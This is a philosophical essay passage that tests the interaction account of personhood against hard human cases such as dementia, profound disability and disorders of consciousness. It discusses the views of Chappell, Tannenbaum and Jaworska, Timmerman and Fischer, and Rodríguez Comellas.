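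Defenders of the account could answer that interaction involves wanting and feeling, at least if it requires real attention to a partner, so anyone who can interact can also be harmed. But then the capacity to be harmed is what matters morally, and a solitary animal that suffers has the same claim. The ability to interact may still affect which kinds of wrong are possible. An owner can make a tortoise suffer by neglecting it but can't lie to it. Smuts could feel that her dog, Safi, had caught her lying about the cookies only because she thought Safi had asked her a question.

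## Human beings who cannot interact

The interaction account may count cats as persons and still exclude some human beings. The difficult cases include a newborn baby, a woman with advanced dementia, a boy with a profound cognitive disability, and a man who has not responded to anyone since a brain injury. If belonging to a kind that normally interacts is enough for personhood, all four are persons because they are human. If personhood requires actual interaction, each is a person only while interacting, and the man may not be one at all. If it requires only the capacity to interact, the account is harder to apply, because the answer depends on what each of them is able to do.

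### A newborn, a woman with dementia and a disabled boy

There is weak evidence that a two-day-old baby can already take part in an exchange, since newborns look away and cry more when a face in front of them goes still. If the account also requires her to address someone, she will probably not be a person until she is about a year old. A defender might reply that she will be able to do so soon. Chappell (2011), in *On the very idea of criteria for personhood*, mentions the usual answer, that a potential prime minister does not have the rights of an actual one. Anyone who adopts the capacity reading has to accept that answer.

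A woman with dementia may no longer speak or recognise her daughter. By Locke's definition she has probably stopped being a person, because she cannot think of herself as the one who brought up a family. On the interaction account she may still be one. If she pushes the spoon away, and relaxes when her daughter puts it down, she may still be answering someone. But the disease can destroy this ability too. Rodríguez Comellas asks whether someone with Alzheimer's disease who suddenly recovered her memory would have begun to be a person again. A defender of the account can reply that an ability which returns without relearning was there all along but blocked. This explains temporary improvements, but it does not help in the last months of the disease, when the ability itself may be gone.

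Many people with profound cognitive disabilities laugh with others, protest, and look for the people they like, so they meet the criterion without speaking. But if the boy has never responded to anything anyone does, then on the capacity reading he has never been a person, whereas the woman was one for most of her life.

### Awareness without a visible response

The man with the brain injury might be able to respond but unable to show it. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned the brain of a 23-year-old woman who was still in a vegetative state five months after a severe brain injury. Patients in this state are awake at times but show no awareness at the bedside. According to *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, the researchers asked her to imagine playing tennis and then to imagine walking through her apartment. Each task produced its own pattern of brain activity, similar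 to that in healthy volunteers.

In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (2024), Bodien, Allanson and colleagues looked for this kind of hidden response in 353 adults at six centres. Trained staff examined each patient at the bedside with a standard scale. Within seven days of that examination, researchers also measured the patient's brain activity while giving commands such as "imagine opening and closing your hand". They used functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood flow, or EEG, which records electrical activity. About a third of the patients had both.

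At the bedside, 241 patients did not respond to commands, but 60 of them (25%) showed on at least one brain measure that they were following a command. Of those 60, 28 were among the 140 patients diagnosed at the bedside as being in a coma or a vegetative state. The other 32 had already shown some sign of awareness, such as following things with their eyes.

The 25% is not a reliable estimate for unresponsive patients in general. The sample was not random, the patients with older injuries had lived long enough to reach a specialised centre, and the rate varied from 2% at one centre to 45% at another. The tests also miss many patients who are aware. Of the 112 patients who responded to commands at the bedside, only 43 (38%) also did so on a brain measure, perhaps because the tasks require several minutes of concentration. *Can she hear me?* (Hawkins 2026) describes a patient who failed such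 a test but later recovered and reported that she had understood the task and tried to do it. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a patient cannot follow the command, though a positive result is good evidence that she is following it.

Following a command is only part of an exchange. But Hawkins also mentions methods that let some patients answer yes-or-no questions by performing mental tasks, and a patient who does this is responding to another person. On the capacity reading, she was already a person before she was scanned, just as a pianist in handcuffs still knows how to play. If actual interaction were necessary, she would have become a person only when the equipment let her answer.

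Chappell makes a similar point about Jean-Dominique Bauby, who worked out how to signal with his eyelid after a catastrophic stroke. It is hard to believe that he was still a person only because he found a way to communicate. The capacity reading can agree, but only by treating the ability as largely internal. Without the eyelid, Bauby would still have been attentive to the people around his bed and ready to answer them, but nobody could have seen this. The account still differs from Locke's, since this is an ability to answer others, but a defender can no longer say that a person's abilities always show in what he does.

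Some human beings lack the ability to interact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* gives the example of babies born without the higher brain, who are incapable of consciousness. The case of a man in a coma is less clear. If he wakes up and can talk as before, it makes sense to say that he kept the ability, as a pianist does while her broken wrist heals. If the injury destroyed the ability, he has to acquire it again by relearning how to respond to people.

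Doctors often cannot tell which of these is true. Hawkins therefore recommends assuming that a patient is conscious when there is doubt, because wrongly denying someone's personhood is worse than wrongly accepting it. Matthew Braddock calls this "precautionary personhood". It is good advice for a nurse deciding whether to talk to the man or give him pain relief but, like Wareham's similar advice about machines, it does not settle whether he is a person.

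### The reply that personhood cannot be lost

Barone and colleagues acknowledge that some people lose the ability to interact. They answer in a footnote, without argument, that "a person cannot lose their status once they have been recognized".

The reply covers the woman with dementia and the man with the brain injury, whom their families have known as persons for years. It less clearly covers the boy. His parents treat him as a person. But if recognising someone as a person means noticing a fact, as a cashier recognises a forged banknote, then on the capacity reading there was never a fact for them to notice. The same is true of a baby who dies before she can respond to anyone.

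If recognition creates the status, the boy is a person because his parents have accepted him as one. This conferral view gives up the claim that personhood does not depend on anyone's decision. A child whom nobody accepted would not be a person. The view also needs to explain what happens when people are wrong. Interrogators in Turing tests have often taken a chatbot for a human being, but hardly anyone would say that this permanently made the program a person.

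A better version leaves out recognition, so that anyone who has been able to interact remains a person for the rest of his life. This would keep personhood objective, because whether someone could once interact is a fact about him. It would also protect a prisoner whose captors never accepted him as a person and then injured him so badly that he could no longer respond.

However, this version widens the definition to include anyone who was once able to interact. Someone who can no longer play the piano is a former pianist, so a defender would have to explain why someone who can no longer interact is not a former person. The boy is still excluded, because he never had the ability.

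### Chappell's argument against criteria

Chappell thinks philosophers are wrong to look for a criterion of personhood at all. "Person" is used here in a moral sense, to mean one of the beings who share equally in the highest moral rights. Chappell argues against "criterialism", the view that a being is a person if and only if it actually has certain properties, such as reason, self-awareness or the capacity to communicate.

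The argument starts from how parents treat their children. A mother asks her three-day-old baby whether he would like some more milk. She knows he cannot consider the question, but she isn't joking. Chappell says she treats him "proleptically", as if he already had the abilities he will develop. As a toddler, he drops a book on his sister's lap, and his mother tells him how kind he is to share it. He may have had no particular purpose until she said this, but her reaction teaches him to see what he did as giving. Children learn to talk in a similar way, because their parents respond to certain sounds as though they were already words.

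If parents waited for a child to show reason and self-awareness before treating him as a person, he might never develop either. Chappell concludes that these properties are part of an ideal that people use to interpret those they already regard as persons, not tests for personhood. People expect that a baby, unlike a fridge, will one day try to talk to them, because they know what human beings are like. For Chappell, being human is enough to make someone a person, but it isn't necessary, since a species of aliens or an exceptional chimpanzee could also qualify.

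Chappell calls the attitude that people take to persons the second-person standpoint, and thinks that they help to make each other persons by taking it. But Chappell refuses to use properties such as the capacity to communicate as a test of personhood, and the ability to interact would be no more acceptable. A mother talks to her newborn before he has answered, and in Chappell's view she is responding to his nature, not his behaviour. So the argument supports a second-person account of how children come to act as persons, but counts against using interaction to decide who is one. Chappell doesn't reject every criterion, because being human is sufficient for personhood. This position is closest to the kind reading.

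The two parts of the view are in some tension, because if every human being is a person from the start, parents cannot make their baby one by talking to him. Chappell responds that "person" has a range of meanings. At one end a person is simply a human animal, and at the other a rational and self-conscious being. Parents help a child who is a person in the first sense become one in the second.

A defender of the capacity reading can accept everything Chappell says about parents, because the way people recognise a person need not be what makes someone a person. Chappell anticipates a reply like this and claims that parents don't use criteria even for judging whether they are right to treat a child as a person. But that is still a claim about parents, and taking this attitude towards something cannot show that the attitude is correct, since some people also talk to their cats and children talk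 to dolls.

Chappell's better argument is about rights. Every human being has the right to free speech, including babies and people who will never speak, but it would be ridiculous to give this right to a horse. Chappell thinks the right depends on whether an individual belongs to a kind whose members characteristically speak. This fits how people think about rights, but there is a simpler explanation. A law that gave free speech only to people who had proved they could talk would be hard to run and easy to abuse, so there is good reason to give the right to everyone, including people who never use it.

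Chappell's example of a disabled boy comes from Nick Hornby's novel *A Long Way Down*. Matty, who is severely disabled, is eight and still has rabbits on his bedroom wall. His mother, Maureen, considers painting the room white, since he doesn't know what rabbits are, but she buys curtains with trains on them, as she might for any boy his age. Chappell finds this partly delusional, but also an exaggerated form of the charity that everyone needs from others. That seems right about Maureen, but a critic can say that she acts out of love for Matty, and that her love doesn't explain what a stranger owes him.

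### Being able to be reared as a person

Tannenbaum and Jaworska (2014) try to explain why a baby has a higher moral status than a dog with similar cognitive abilities. Their answer is that the baby can take part in a "person-rearing relationship", in which someone brings her up to be a person, and the dog cannot. This relationship changes what kind of activity the baby is engaged in. For example, a baby who holds out a piece of toast to her father may be starting to learn how people share a meal, although a dog could learn a trick with much the same movement. They argue that the ability to engage in such activities has the same type of value as the intellectual and emotional sophistication that gives adults their high status.

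The proposal bases moral status on the capacity to be reared in this way. A neglected baby in an orphanage has this capacity even if nobody is bringing her up, so her status does not depend on whether anyone cares about her. The proposal resembles the interaction account in this respect and in being relational, but it does not imply that the baby is already a person in the metaphysical sense.

The boy is a harder case, because no upbringing will give him an adult's abilities. In *The Problem with Person-Rearing Accounts of Moral Status*, Timmerman and Fischer (2019) explain how the proposal covers severely disabled people. A parent can use a goal that is out of reach as a guide to the next best thing. A father whose son will never run his own life might still let him choose between two shirts by reaching for one. The goal makes sense for the boy but not for a dog, because the boy, unlike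 the dog, would need an adult's abilities to flourish.

That last step needs a theory of flourishing, and Timmerman and Fischer argue that both available theories face problems. On the first theory, what is good for an individual depends on what is normal for its species. They imagine Anomaly, a child who has human parents and looks human but belongs to a new species because of a large mutation. Her mind will never develop beyond that of a two-year-old, which is normal for her species. She would therefore have a lower moral status than a disabled human child with the same abilities.

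On the other theory, flourishing depends on an individual's own genetic potential. If two babies have the same disability, one because of a genetic defect and the other because something went wrong in her development, only the second gets the higher status, because only she ever had the potential to become an independent person. Timmerman and Fischer imagine a puppy, Briefly, whose genes a scientist edits so that he could grow up to be a person. The scientist soon changes her mind and reverses the edit. They think this lost potential makes no difference to Briefly's status, and they ask why it should make a difference to the baby's.

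The comparison between the two babies is the most damaging because it doesn't require a new species or a sudden change of mind. If a doctor learned from a blood test that a child's disability was genetic, the doctor would know more about its cause, but it is very hard to believe that the child's moral status would have fallen. The proposal also does little for an unresponsive patient, because someone who cannot take part in any relationship cannot take part in being reared.

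### Persons by nature

Rodríguez Comellas, following Spaemann, holds that every human being is a person by nature. On this view all four people are persons for the same reason, and nobody has to find out what the man with the brain injury can do. Rodríguez Comellas distinguishes the dignity people can gain or lose through their actions from the unchanging dignity of every human being. He also bases personhood on relations with others, which seems to leave out the boy. But he doesn't require these relations to be equal, so someone who only receives care is a full member of the community.

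Rodríguez Comellas is replying to Aaltola's 2010 article about capacities, not to the interactive approach she defends elsewhere. That approach never required higher cognitive capacities, so his doubts about whether animals have them don't count against it. His claim that a human being remains a person after losing a function does apply to the interactive approach, since the ability to interact is one of the functions people lose.

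Aaltola objected that Matilda is not moderately musical just because most members of her species are. Rodríguez Comellas answers that Matilda's potential for music is a mere possibility, in that it could come about without contradiction, while a human being's potential for reason is real because it is grounded in what he already is. This answer works well for the newborn, whose brain is developing in the usual way. It is less convincing for the boy if his brain never formed the structures he would need. He seems to lack the potential if it depends on his own body, and if it depends on what other human beings can do, Aaltola's objection applies again.

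The best reply is that an individual's nature includes what it is supposed to be able to do. A heart that cannot pump is still a heart, but a defective one, because pumping is what hearts are for. Likewise, the boy's inability to answer his father is a disability, while a tortoise that cannot answer is healthy. Chappell uses a similar point against philosophers who judge each individual only by its own characteristics, since they have trouble explaining why having an animal's mental abilities is a misfortune for a human being.

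So membership of a kind matters for deciding who is badly off. But showing that it also makes someone a person takes a further argument, because a defective heart may still be a heart even if it can't do anything that makes hearts valuable. The boy's claim to care can also rest on his ability to feel pain or comfort. If he has that ability, other people can wrong him whether or not he is a person.

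A defender of the interaction account could still adopt the kind reading so that all four people count as persons. But Boethius, who defined a person by a rational nature, would count the same four, and so would anyone who chose some other ability that human beings normally have. If being human is enough, the choice between reason and interaction affects only whether gorillas, dolphins and other nonhuman beings are persons.
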